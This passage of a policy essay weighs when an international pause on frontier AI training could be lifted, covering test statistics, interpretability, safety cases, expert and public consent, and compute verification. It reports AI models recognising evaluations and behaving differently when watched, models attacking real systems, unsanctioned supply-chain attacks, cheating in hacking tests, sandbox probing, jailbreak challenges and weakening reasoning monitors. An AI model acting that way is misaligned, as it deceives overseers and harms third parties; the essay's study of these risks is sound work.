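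A system that passed every such test would be safe only while its developer controlled access to it. AISI notes that anyone who has a model's weights can easily remove its trained refusals and switch off the external monitors. The tests also measure what people can get a model to do, so they provide little evidence about what it might do unprompted.

### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose a model fails each trial with fixed probability p, and testers run n independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

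| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per day at that rate, if the model does 100 million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |

A large developer can afford to run three million short questions, but three million tasks that each take an AI agent a day would require more than 8,000 years of total running time, which could be split among many copies. A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so testers would then need 4.7 million trials to show that the rate is at most one in a million.

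This arithmetic makes the 2025 jailbreak results less surprising. If each of the 183 testers counts as one trial, their failure to find a universal jailbreak shows only that fewer than about 1.6% of similar testers would succeed. In the later open challenge, four of 339 participants (1.2%) got answers to every question, and one (0.3%) had a universal jailbreak. Both rates are below 1.6%, so the later result is consistent with the earlier one, although the system and the questions had changed in between.

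Small counts can also make one defence look better than another by chance. Cunningham and colleagues recorded 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attacking queries against the old classifiers, or about one in 53,000. An early version of their replacement had two in 226,000, or one in 113,000. But with only two vulnerabilities recorded, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 36,000, worse than the old system's measured rate.

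All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. This assumption fails if a model can recognise a test. If a model behaves well whenever it detects an evaluation but sometimes misbehaves otherwise, it will pass every trial it detects, and three million such trials provide no more evidence about real use than one does. This can happen even if no developer has deliberately trained the model to game the tests.

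Current models often recognise tests. Forkast reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of this in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. If evaluators could identify and discard those samples, they would need about 5.1 million trials instead of three million. But they can generally count only the cases in which a model shows signs of recognising the test, so they don't know how many to discard. Hiding the test is also hard. When AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

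A model's belief that it is in a test can also make its behaviour worse. In the July incidents, Anthropic's models had been told that their environments were simulated. Anthropic's preliminary finding is that when the models saw evidence that they were on the real internet, they may have interpreted it to fit this belief, and they carried on attacking. A model may therefore behave either better or worse in a test than it would in real use.

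### Interpretability

Evaluators could avoid part of this problem by examining how a model produces its answers as well as the answers themselves. The most ambitious version of this approach, which Finke traces to work by Chris Olah, Nelson Elhage and colleagues, would break a model's computation down into "features", patterns of internal activity that each stand for one concept, such as a particular city or the idea of deception. If researchers had a complete list of a model's features and knew when each one arises, they could look for dangerous ones directly. Finke's version of the condition requires a model above a set level of capability whose outputs can be explained by a complete set of features that people can understand.

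Individual units inside a network usually help represent many unrelated concepts, so researchers train a second network to re-express the first network's activity as features, only a few of which are active at a time. They can test the result by checking whether the model still gives the same outputs when it runs on the reconstructed activity. They can also strengthen or suppress one feature and see whether the outputs change as expected from its label. In a harder test, one team would hide a fault in a model and another team, given no hints, would have to find it using only the features.

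None of these tests shows that a list is exhaustive. Even if a set of features reproduced 99.9% of a model's outputs, the dangerous behaviour could be in the remaining 0.1%. Researchers also get different features depending on how many they let the second network find, so there is no fixed total to count towards. A list with millions of entries is also too long for people to read, so other AI models would have to label most of it. A 2025 survey of open problems by Lee Sharkey and colleagues describes most interpretability researchers as working within this approach, but Finke finds no agreed way to turn the idea into a condition for resuming.

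By late 2026 interpretability was most useful for narrower jobs. Cunningham and colleagues trained simple detectors, called linear probes, on a model's internal activity. The probes recognised harmful exchanges about as well as small separate classifiers, with negligible extra computation. Anthropic is using interpretability to find out what its models concluded about their surroundings during the July incidents. In both cases researchers already know what they are looking for, whereas an exhaustive account would also have to reveal dangers nobody had thought of.

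Meanwhile, overseers may be losing an easier way to see what models are doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of trouble. Forkast reported that this monitoring had become less dependable with Astra. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, warned that scaling up "opaque recurrence", in which a model does more of its thinking without writing it down, could destroy it. If a treaty relied on written reasoning as evidence, the next change in model design could remove that evidence.

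### Safety cases and alignment audits

A safety case combines the available evidence into one argument. AISI defines that argument as holding only "within a particular training or deployment context", so a case for using a model inside a company would not cover its release to the public.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is among the most detailed public examples. Its section on misaligned models in high-stakes settings covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, and rests on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly. The third is that undetected severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Others are that monitoring and isolation would probably limit the damage from a misaligned model. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment.

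Anthropic supports the third claim with four strands of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how it trained these particular models, and a direct assessment of their alignment. Each strand alone makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can justify "very unlikely" if they would fail for different reasons. If both the earlier models and the current ones passed their audits by recognising that they were being tested, the first and last strands share a weakness, and combining them strengthens the argument less than it seems to. Anthropic lists test recognition among the argument's limitations.

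The seventh claim, that Anthropic has considered the right threats, is even harder to test, because a reviewer can check every step of a safety case and still miss a danger that none of the steps mentions. Anthropic similarly overlooked outside evaluations in its security work in the spring.

The direct evidence in a safety case comes largely from alignment audits, in which evaluators place a model in many situations and score what it does. In its July system card for Opus 5, Anthropic called the model its most aligned to date on an automated audit. In OpenAI's simulated hacking tests, which were also audits, Astra never attacked the surrounding systems. On a similar measure, how often a model goes beyond its authorised target, OpenAI reported 0% for Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards.

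AISI reached a less comforting result in September. In its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both results can be correct, since they come from different scenarios, but a government would reach opposite conclusions depending on which it read. If a treaty required a good audit score before limits were relaxed, it would have to specify who writes the scenarios, and should probably keep them secret from developers. People would also need to read the transcripts, because AISI found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

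### Carrying evidence from weaker models to stronger ones

The main objection to all these milestones is that researchers can reach them only with existing models, while raising a cap would allow models that nobody has trained yet. A method that works on weaker models may stop working on stronger ones. Anthropic concedes in its risk report that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

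Safeguards do not seem to improve automatically as models become more capable. AISI compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attack, and found that the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A stronger model can be easier to misuse, because an attacker can converse with it in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model does not understand.

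Some evidence suggests that alignment has so far tended to improve with capability. In June Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was less aligned than the company's more capable recent models. But stronger models may be better at recognising an audit, so their higher scores may not mean they are better aligned. Astra improved on OpenAI's tests but got worse on AISI's.

Others would raise the cap in small steps and run new tests at each one, so that no one has to extrapolate far from the evidence. Anthropic already relies on comparison to some extent. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the alignment risk update for Anthropic's newest models as a "delta", or difference from an earlier assessment. This saves work when little has changed, but small errors accumulate. If each step had an independent 5% chance of hiding an important change, ten steps would have about a 40% chance of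 hiding at least one.

A third reply is that the testing method can carry over to new models even if the results do not. Developers would first show that the tests catch models with known faults, then repeat every test on each new model. One suitable test case is the model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 flawed environments. If auditors who knew nothing of its history could identify its faults, that would be good evidence for their methods. However, a stronger model could still develop a subtler fault than any that researchers know how to plant.

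A pause would also allow researchers to test whether methods developed on small models work on larger ones. Under the MIRI draft, companies could keep running existing models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, while new models would have to stay below 10²⁴. Researchers could develop a method on new models of around 10²² FLOP, write down what it predicts, and then try it on an existing model trained with a thousand times as much compute. If the method failed, the parties would have a strong reason not to raise the cap. If it succeeded several times, they could reasonably expect it to keep working after a small increase, although the experiment would not test it on anything more capable than today's best models.

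How much of this evidence is enough depends on whether people could recover from a mistake. If the developer could notice and repair the damage from a misaligned model at the next level, evidence from weaker models only has to make such damage unlikely, because the developer can find and fix remaining problems by testing the new model. Anthropic's risk report makes a similar distinction and has separate arguments for reversible and irreversible threats. MIRI's researchers expect the first serious failure with superintelligence to be irreversible. If so, a method has to work the first time anyone uses it on such a system, and no number of successes with weaker models can fully establish that it will.

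## Scientific consensus, public consent and social readiness as conditions

If no test can settle whether a stronger model would be safe, some group of people has to judge when the evidence is good enough. The best-known proposal of this kind is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep control of it, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the broadcaster Steve Bannon, according to Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

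The signatories do not all agree on how the prohibition should end. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry sees no need to build superintelligence at all. The text goes further than Russell's description, because the prohibition would continue if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public still refused it. It does not specify who would determine whether either condition had been met, or how large a majority would be enough.

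### MIRI's conditions

Scher and colleagues present their draft treaty as a practical version of this prohibition. They write that the conditions for lifting its limits "may include" four things:

- an alignment research field with a years-long record of solving problems
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution

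World leaders could add other conditions to the list, such as dealing with unemployment or the concentration of power. Public support is not on the list, so citizens would influence how the pause ends only through their governments.

A consensus would be more credible if researchers had spent years predicting faults in new models and repairing them, because a council could then check how often they had been right. Without such a record, the council would have to rely much more on opinion.

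The draft does not define "strong" controls. Finke suggests judging them by how well they prevent incidents with current technology. That would work better for misuse than for proliferation, since a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them. The condition might be impossible to meet for models already in circulation.

### Measuring a scientific consensus

The largest body of evidence on AI researchers' views is a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them. In it, 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). These figures imply that the half with the higher estimates averaged at least 27%.

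Another question asked how likely an "extremely bad" outcome would be if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues report that 38% of respondents put this at 10% or more, which leaves 62% below. The survey was not about lifting a pause, but its results show how much depends on the rule for counting:

| Possible rule for lifting a pause | 2023 result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of extinction or disempowerment is at most 5% | 5% | Yes |
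| Mean estimate is at most 5% | 16.2% | No |
| More than half put an extremely bad outcome below 10% | 62% | Yes |
| At least two-thirds put it below 10% | 62% | No |

Two of these rules for ending a pause were already met before any pause began. They are also very lenient. Scher and colleagues point out that governments routinely take strict measures against risks hundreds of times less likely than 10%. But a survey would struggle to measure a stricter limit of, say, one in a thousand, because people tend to answer in round numbers like 1% or 5%.

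The choice of experts matters just as much. When organisers put nearly the same question to the audience of a public event at Harvard, the median answer fell between 40% and 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk* attributes the gap partly to self-selection and partly to changes in wording and the passage of time. People can also select themselves out by declining to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to the 2023 survey and declined because many questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. About one in seven of those invited took part.

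A standing council would face the same difficulty. People who worry about AI are more likely to become safety researchers, and many of those who know the newest models best work for companies that want to train the next ones. Appointing famous researchers would not help much. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the organisers of another survey, who complained that a few powerful people drown out the wide range of views among AI researchers. The parties could instead draw members at random from a large pool of published researchers in several countries, and fix the pool before anyone knows which views are most common in it.

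Experts may find it easier to agree on a policy than on a probability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. People who put the risk at 3% and people who put it at 30% can both hold that view. Finke proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on what the risks are and which methods for addressing them look most promising, and expects contradictory answers at first but thinks beliefs will converge as the risks become more apparent.

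Agreement alone is not enough. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human experts. But the models learned from overlapping text, which probably included published expert estimates, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. A council whose members all relied on the same few studies would have a milder version of this problem.

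Some disagreement will remain, and the parties need a rule for handling it. Requiring the council to be unanimous would let one member prolong the pause indefinitely, but a council that ignores minorities may ignore the first person to notice a flaw. If a member describes a specific way in which a method might fail, the council could be required to investigate before it decides. If a member simply thinks the risk is higher, the council could record the view and proceed. OpenAI's September guidelines already require a team to answer a dissenting report before a training run. A determined opponent could keep thinking of new failures, so the council would also need a deadline for raising them.

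Experts could all give the same forecast about AI and still be very unsure of it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) tracks experts' forecasts and finds that roughly half of the total variation comes from disagreement between experts and half from the uncertainty each one expresses.

### A probability or a list of problems

Finke compares two tasks that the parties could give a council. The first is to estimate the overall likelihood of a catastrophe, such as human extinction within 25 years, both with the agreement in place and without it. If the agreement no longer made much difference, the parties would end it. (Finke's text has them ending it when the likelihood is substantially lower with the agreement in place. This is presumably a slip, since that is when the agreement does the most good.)

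Comparing the two cases helps avoid misreading low estimates. An expert may give a low estimate because they expect governments to restrict AI strictly. If the parties then lifted the restrictions because estimates were low, they would remove the reason for those low estimates. Experts often attach such conditions to their views. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September, expects humanity to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence "without more robust alignment", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

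An overall estimate of extinction risk can include dangers that nobody has written into a treaty. But nobody can check it, and because extinction would happen at most once, no expert can build up a record of predicting it. It also gives researchers little guidance, since two members might both say 2%, one because of engineered pandemics and the other because of AI that escapes control. Axios observes that such probabilistic language sounds foreign to most people, so a government that lifted a pause because an estimate had fallen from 3% to 1% would have trouble explaining its decision to voters.

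Finke's main concern is sovereignty. A government might care more about mass unemployment than the council does, or accept more risk, and would then resent having to follow the council's number.

The second task is to judge whether researchers have solved a list of specific problems. The parties negotiate the list themselves, so they still decide which dangers count. One item might require auditors to find faults that another team had planted in a large model. Experts who disagree about the chance of extinction could still agree on whether the auditors had succeeded.

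A list may be incomplete, so researchers could solve every problem on it while an unforeseen danger remained. The treaty could let the council add problems later, but governments would then lose some of the certainty that a list gives them. The list still seems the better main condition, because people can check it and work towards it. The council could publish its overall estimate alongside the list. If the estimate stayed high after researchers had solved every listed problem, the parties would know that the list was missing something.

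### Public consent

Polls suggest that many Americans would support the Statement's approach. Hardin reported that in a Future of Life Institute poll, 64% wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, while 5% supported unregulated development. The institute was campaigning for the prohibition, but established pollsters have also found widespread unease. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

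Part of that range comes from the wording, which differed in every poll. Wording would matter even more if a poll decided whether training could resume. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports 86% support for a guaranteed off switch, but few people would object to an off switch if they weren't told its drawbacks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The same public could therefore seem to favour or oppose a pause, depending on the options the poll offers.

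Chance can also affect whether a poll reaches a threshold, because a poll of about 1,000 people has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points. Suppose a treaty required 60% support for lifting a pause and the true level was 58%. One poll would have about a 10% chance of showing 60% or more. If the parties polled every month, the chance that at least one poll in a year reached the threshold would be about 70%. A treaty that relied on polls would therefore have to specify in advance the question, the number of polls and how to average them.

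A referendum would give a clearer mandate, but the United States has no procedure for a national one. A vote in the legislature is more practical, and legislators can hear evidence before they decide. The US Senate must already approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, but that vote comes at the start of a pause. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could later raise the cap without a vote in any legislature, so requiring public consent to end the pause would take a separate clause.

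It is also unclear whose consent should count. The United States and China, which would govern the pause in the MIRI draft, have only about a fifth of the world's population. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by one of the Statement's signatories, argues for a global consensus because everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but only some would share the gains. Finke notes that data on public support for limiting AI is sparse in most countries. China has no competitive national elections, so outsiders would have trouble telling public consent from official policy there. The parties would probably have to let each state approve the end of the pause by its own procedures, so only some publics would have a real say.

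### Technical standards or a democratic mandate

Some advocates of AI safety would drop public consent as a condition and rely on rigorous technical standards. They doubt that a worldwide mandate is achievable and do not trust the typical voter to judge whether training a larger model is safe. Standards can specify in advance what a developer must demonstrate, whereas a campaign or an unrelated scandal could change a vote.

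Their opponents distrust the people who would write the standards. AI companies have most of the relevant expertise and a strong interest in continuing, so the standards might make business as usual look like caution. These opponents also expect the public to tolerate less risk than technical experts do, and see that as an advantage.

That expectation may be wrong. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 64% said AI was developing too fast, but about half also thought it highly important for the government to promote technological innovation. After several years without new models, the public might want to resume training before scientists did. The Statement requires both conditions, so public impatience alone could not end the prohibition.

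The decision to lift a pause has a factual part and a moral part. Experts are better placed to judge how likely a method is to fail, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk everyone else should bear in exchange for medical advances or national power. In a survey behind the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. Another expert could accept the same estimate but be willing to tolerate a higher risk.

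Legislatures could decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and which problems researchers must solve, and leave experts to judge whether researchers have solved them. This would keep voters out of technical disputes and limit the experts' power. The main drawback is that if the pause lasted 15 years, the legislators who set the risk limit might all have left office by the time anyone applied it, so legislatures would need to review it periodically.

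### Preparing society

A model could work as its developers intend and still put millions of people out of work. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by employees, states that companies, governments and society may need extra time to deal with emerging risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. Ortutay and Sanders reported that about eight in ten Americans want the government to make protecting workers a priority.

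Finke suggests requiring each signatory to submit a contingency plan in an agreed format before the parties relax the limits. The plan would cover domestic effects, such as rapid job losses, and how the state would act internationally once advanced AI existed. Anyone could check that a plan had been submitted, but not whether it would be carried out, since a later government might refuse to pay for it. A stricter condition would require laws that trigger specific measures automatically, such as raising unemployment benefits when employment falls below a set level.

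Cyber defence is easier to test. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* predict that cybercrime losses in 2031 would be about 52% higher if AI progressed rapidly than if it progressed slowly. Scher and colleagues expect a dangerous period in which AI can attack critical systems that nobody has yet hardened. During a pause, defenders could use existing models to find and repair flaws without facing stronger attackers every few months. Before raising the cap, the parties could require a sample of power grids and hospitals to withstand an attack by the best existing model. Passing would show that defenders had caught up with current AI, but a stronger model might still find flaws the existing one had missed.

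Some kinds of readiness may take decades or never arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. No inspector could certify that a democracy was safe from this. If a treaty required every kind of readiness, the least prepared country could keep all the others from resuming.

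It would make sense to limit the condition to areas where one country's weakness endangers its neighbours, such as defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Each government could mostly set its own employment policy, although workers could still lose their jobs to a model trained abroad.

### A record free of incidents

The parties could also wait until AI had caused no serious harm for several years. Finke notes that courts and insurers already have ways of measuring damage, though it may be unclear whether the AI system, its user, its owner or its manufacturer was responsible. Opponents of lifting the pause could stage incidents to prolong it.

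Even an honest record would be weak evidence about rare disasters. If models under the cap had the same chance of causing a catastrophe every year, five years without one would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with an annual chance as high as 45%. After ten years without one, the upper bound would still be 26%. Smaller incidents provide more data, but they help only if they predict large ones well.

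The bigger problem is that the incident record covers only models within the cap. People have years to discover these models' weaknesses, and companies keep patching them, which alone could make the number of incidents fall steadily. A model trained above the cap might have abilities that no existing model has, and its users would have to learn its weaknesses from scratch.

A made-up example shows how little a record without serious incidents should change anyone's mind about the danger of more capable models. Suppose a government thinks the next level of capability is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. It thinks existing models have a 90% chance of going five years without a serious incident if the next level is safe, and an 80% chance if it is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, five years without a serious incident should lower its estimate of the probability of danger from 50% to 47%, while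 an incident should raise it to 67%. With these numbers, an incident is a much stronger reason to delay raising the cap than five years without one is to raise it.

### A single global project

MIRI's last condition concerns who builds frontier AI. Finke argues that some of the danger comes from competition, because developers who would like to slow down fear that others will overtake them. If states put frontier development into one jointly supervised project and kept everyone else under the cap, the project could spend longer on safety without being overtaken.

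This condition is unusual because meeting it would not make any AI model safer by itself. It would allow one developer to resume, but that developer would still need to know when it was safe to train a larger model, and MIRI's phrase "due caution" does not specify when that would be. The project would at least make that decision under better conditions, with no competitor about to overtake it and with governments able to impose new restrictions on a single organisation.

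Scher and colleagues worry that, on the present course, between one and ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. A global project would put more governments in charge, but it would also concentrate a great deal of power by gathering the most capable models in one place, where a faction or a single state might seize them. Finke points out that the project could become powerful compared with any one member, and that few states are likely to want such a rival. If the treaty required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the pause in force by refusing to join.

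## Verification and enforcement that must work before limits are raised

Even if scientists and voters agreed that larger models were safe to train, each government would still want to know that the others were keeping to the new limit. Compliance can be harder to check after the limit is raised than it was when the pause began.

Under a full stop, any large training run breaks the rules, so inspectors only have to find out whether one is happening. Once the parties allow some training, permitted and forbidden runs can use the same chips in the same building. Inspectors then have to know which run they are looking at and how many operations it has used. They also have to know which model it started from, because a developer could exceed the cap by training one model in ten successive runs that each stay under it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability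 to restrain AI, concludes that if some training is allowed, monitoring must verify that only approved work is running.

Relaxing the limits also removes the inspectors' most reliable fallback. *The Closing Window* suggests that if states stop trusting the monitoring, they could disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the hardware has no power. This is expensive even during a full stop, because companies can no longer run their existing models. After the cap rises, it would also prevent the training that the new limits permit.

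### Finding the chips

All the other checks depend on knowing where the chips are. New chips are fairly easy to follow because their supply chain is narrow. For example, only three firms make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

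Chips already in use are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has traced only 15% of them to specific buildings. Epoch relied on public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments could do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten think that roughly a million chips might remain unaccounted for. An international register of chips and data centres is still only a proposal.

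Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. This works well for sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, the power used by roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state deliberately hiding a site could conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

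How much a hidden site matters depends on the cap. With H100s at full speed, a secret run would reach various caps in these times:

| Chips at the hidden site | Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP | Cap of 10²⁵ | Cap of 10²⁶ | Cap of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |

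Raising the cap makes violations easier to detect, because a cheater needs a larger site or more time to exceed it. This benefit shrinks as algorithms improve.

### Inspectors and power meters

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as currently deployable and notes its long record in other fields, such as monitoring nuclear materials. However, inspection takes a lot of labour and does not provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can count chips and check seals, but they cannot see what a chip is computing.

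A power meter can fill part of that gap. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Running a finished model for many users usually produces no such rhythm. A meter clamped to the supply cable can detect the pattern without relying on equipment the operator controls.

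Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated data to test whether power readings can reveal AI training. In five-minute recordings, their method caught at least 96% of training runs that nobody was trying to hide, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large run. The meter needed to take only two readings a second. Of the eight ways they tried to conceal a run, the best hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87% of runs hidden this way. Hiding also meant that a small test model needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality.

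These results have not yet been confirmed in a real data centre, and the team still lacks the equipment for its planned study on real multi-chip hardware. A bigger problem for ending a pause is that the meter detects a rhythm but cannot identify the training run that produces it. Kimpson and colleagues note that permitted training would trigger the detector too. To identify the run and its size, inspectors would also need to measure total energy use, which puts only a loose limit on how much computing a cheating operator could have done. Power meters are therefore much better suited to policing a full stop than a partial one.

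### Checking what the chips compute

Measurements taken closer to the chip reveal more about its workload. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fast probe on one chip's power cables distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. In another experiment, readings from the chip's own sensors identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but this fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads when they were disguised. Both methods identify the type of work but don't show whether a training run is the one the developer declared.

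To check what a developer declares about its computing, inspectors have to compare the declaration with a record the developer cannot change. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes capturing all the data that enters or leaves a data centre and storing a time-stamped hash of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. Inspectors could later ask the operator to show that the declared work matches the recorded traffic. They could also repeat a sample of the declared training on chips they trust and compare the results. Both methods are still in development, and neither can detect computing at an undeclared site.

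Better algorithms make any cap on the size of training runs less restrictive, so inspectors must look at training methods as well as size. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers reviewing permitted training runs for new methods. It also considers screening how existing models are used, to detect forbidden research, but running a model takes so few chips that screening would give high confidence only if inspectors monitored virtually every relevant cluster.

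Chips could also enforce the cap themselves, for example by counting operations and stopping at a limit. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include such mechanisms in their plan for a global "pause button" but concede that those requiring hardware changes are not ready.

Until better tools exist, the parties could make the inspectors' job easier by allowing larger training runs at only a few named sites, where inspectors would have full access. Any sign of large-scale training elsewhere would still be a violation.

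### Whistleblowers and intelligence services

Meters and inspections can cover only known sites, so finding a secret project would depend heavily on people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research their draft agreement would restrict. That is few enough for governments to interview many of them and to notice if a group of leading researchers stopped publishing or changed jobs together.

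Verification through intelligence services and whistleblower programmes needs no new technology, because both already exist. But nobody outside the services knows how often they would find a hidden project, and they may be unwilling to show other governments evidence that would expose a source. Smaller sites also employ fewer people who could talk.

Allowing some large training runs also makes whistleblowing harder. During a full pause, a technician who sees a large run knows that it is illegal. After the cap rises, the technician would also need to know how large the run was and what the company had told inspectors to tell whether it broke the rules.

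### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Evaluators working inside a company could often tell a permitted run from a forbidden one. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

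Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluation, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the incident's timing supports its argument. Embedded evaluators could also have checked whether OpenAI had the evidence of alignment it said it needed before restarting its largest run in August.

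The first arrangements are only weeks old. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. The team has six members, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Altman had promised that OpenAI would do the same, and on November 16 the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements gave them less than employee-level access.

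Critics doubt that such evaluators can restrain a company. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to company employees and that its office building also hosts some of those employees. A law could give evaluators authority that companies cannot revoke, and in November Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators part of federal legislation. It would be harder to find enough experts with no ties to the industry.

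Under an international agreement, the Chinese government would probably not accept an American nonprofit's word that an American company was obeying the cap, and the US government would be just as wary of a Chinese evaluator. Each would want to send its own inspectors into the other's laboratories or use a jointly chosen team, but neither arrangement would reveal a secret government project.

### Penalties and a shared off switch

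*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) points out that verification tools are designed to detect violations and do not enforce compliance on their own. Scher and colleagues would respond to violations first with diplomacy and economic sanctions and, if those failed, would let states use other means to disrupt a dangerous project. These measures could work against a small country but would be much weaker against the United States or China, whose cooperation the agreement depends on.

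The larger the penalty for cheating, the less reliable detection has to be. Suppose a state would gain G from a secret run that nobody discovered and lose L if others caught it. If the chance of detection is d, cheating is worthwhile on average when (1 − d)G is greater than dL, so deterrence requires d to be at least G/(G + L). If the gain is four times the loss, inspectors must catch at least 80% of violations, or about 67% if the parties double the penalty. The gain may be very large. Anthropic, quoted in Quartz, warns that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". The formula also holds only if a state caught cheating gains nothing, so inspectors would have to catch the run before it produced a usable model.

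A shared off switch would make the penalty more certain. One design is a chip that works only while it holds a valid digital licence, which it must renew regularly. If Washington and Beijing both had to sign each licence, either could stop the chips by refusing. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include some kind of kill switch. Such a switch would be very hard to add to existing chips without physical access to them. Governments would also worry that hackers, or a rival in an unrelated dispute, might use it to shut down AI services that hospitals and banks relied on.

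A simpler arrangement is available now, because the operator of a large data centre can cut the power to every chip from a single point. Before raising the cap, the parties could require a drill in which each state shut down a site chosen by the other side and foreign inspectors confirmed that it had no power. This would show that the state could stop its own developers, although it might still refuse in a real dispute. The parties should also agree on the penalties before the cap rises, because afterwards a state that wanted to cheat would have a reason to keep them weak.

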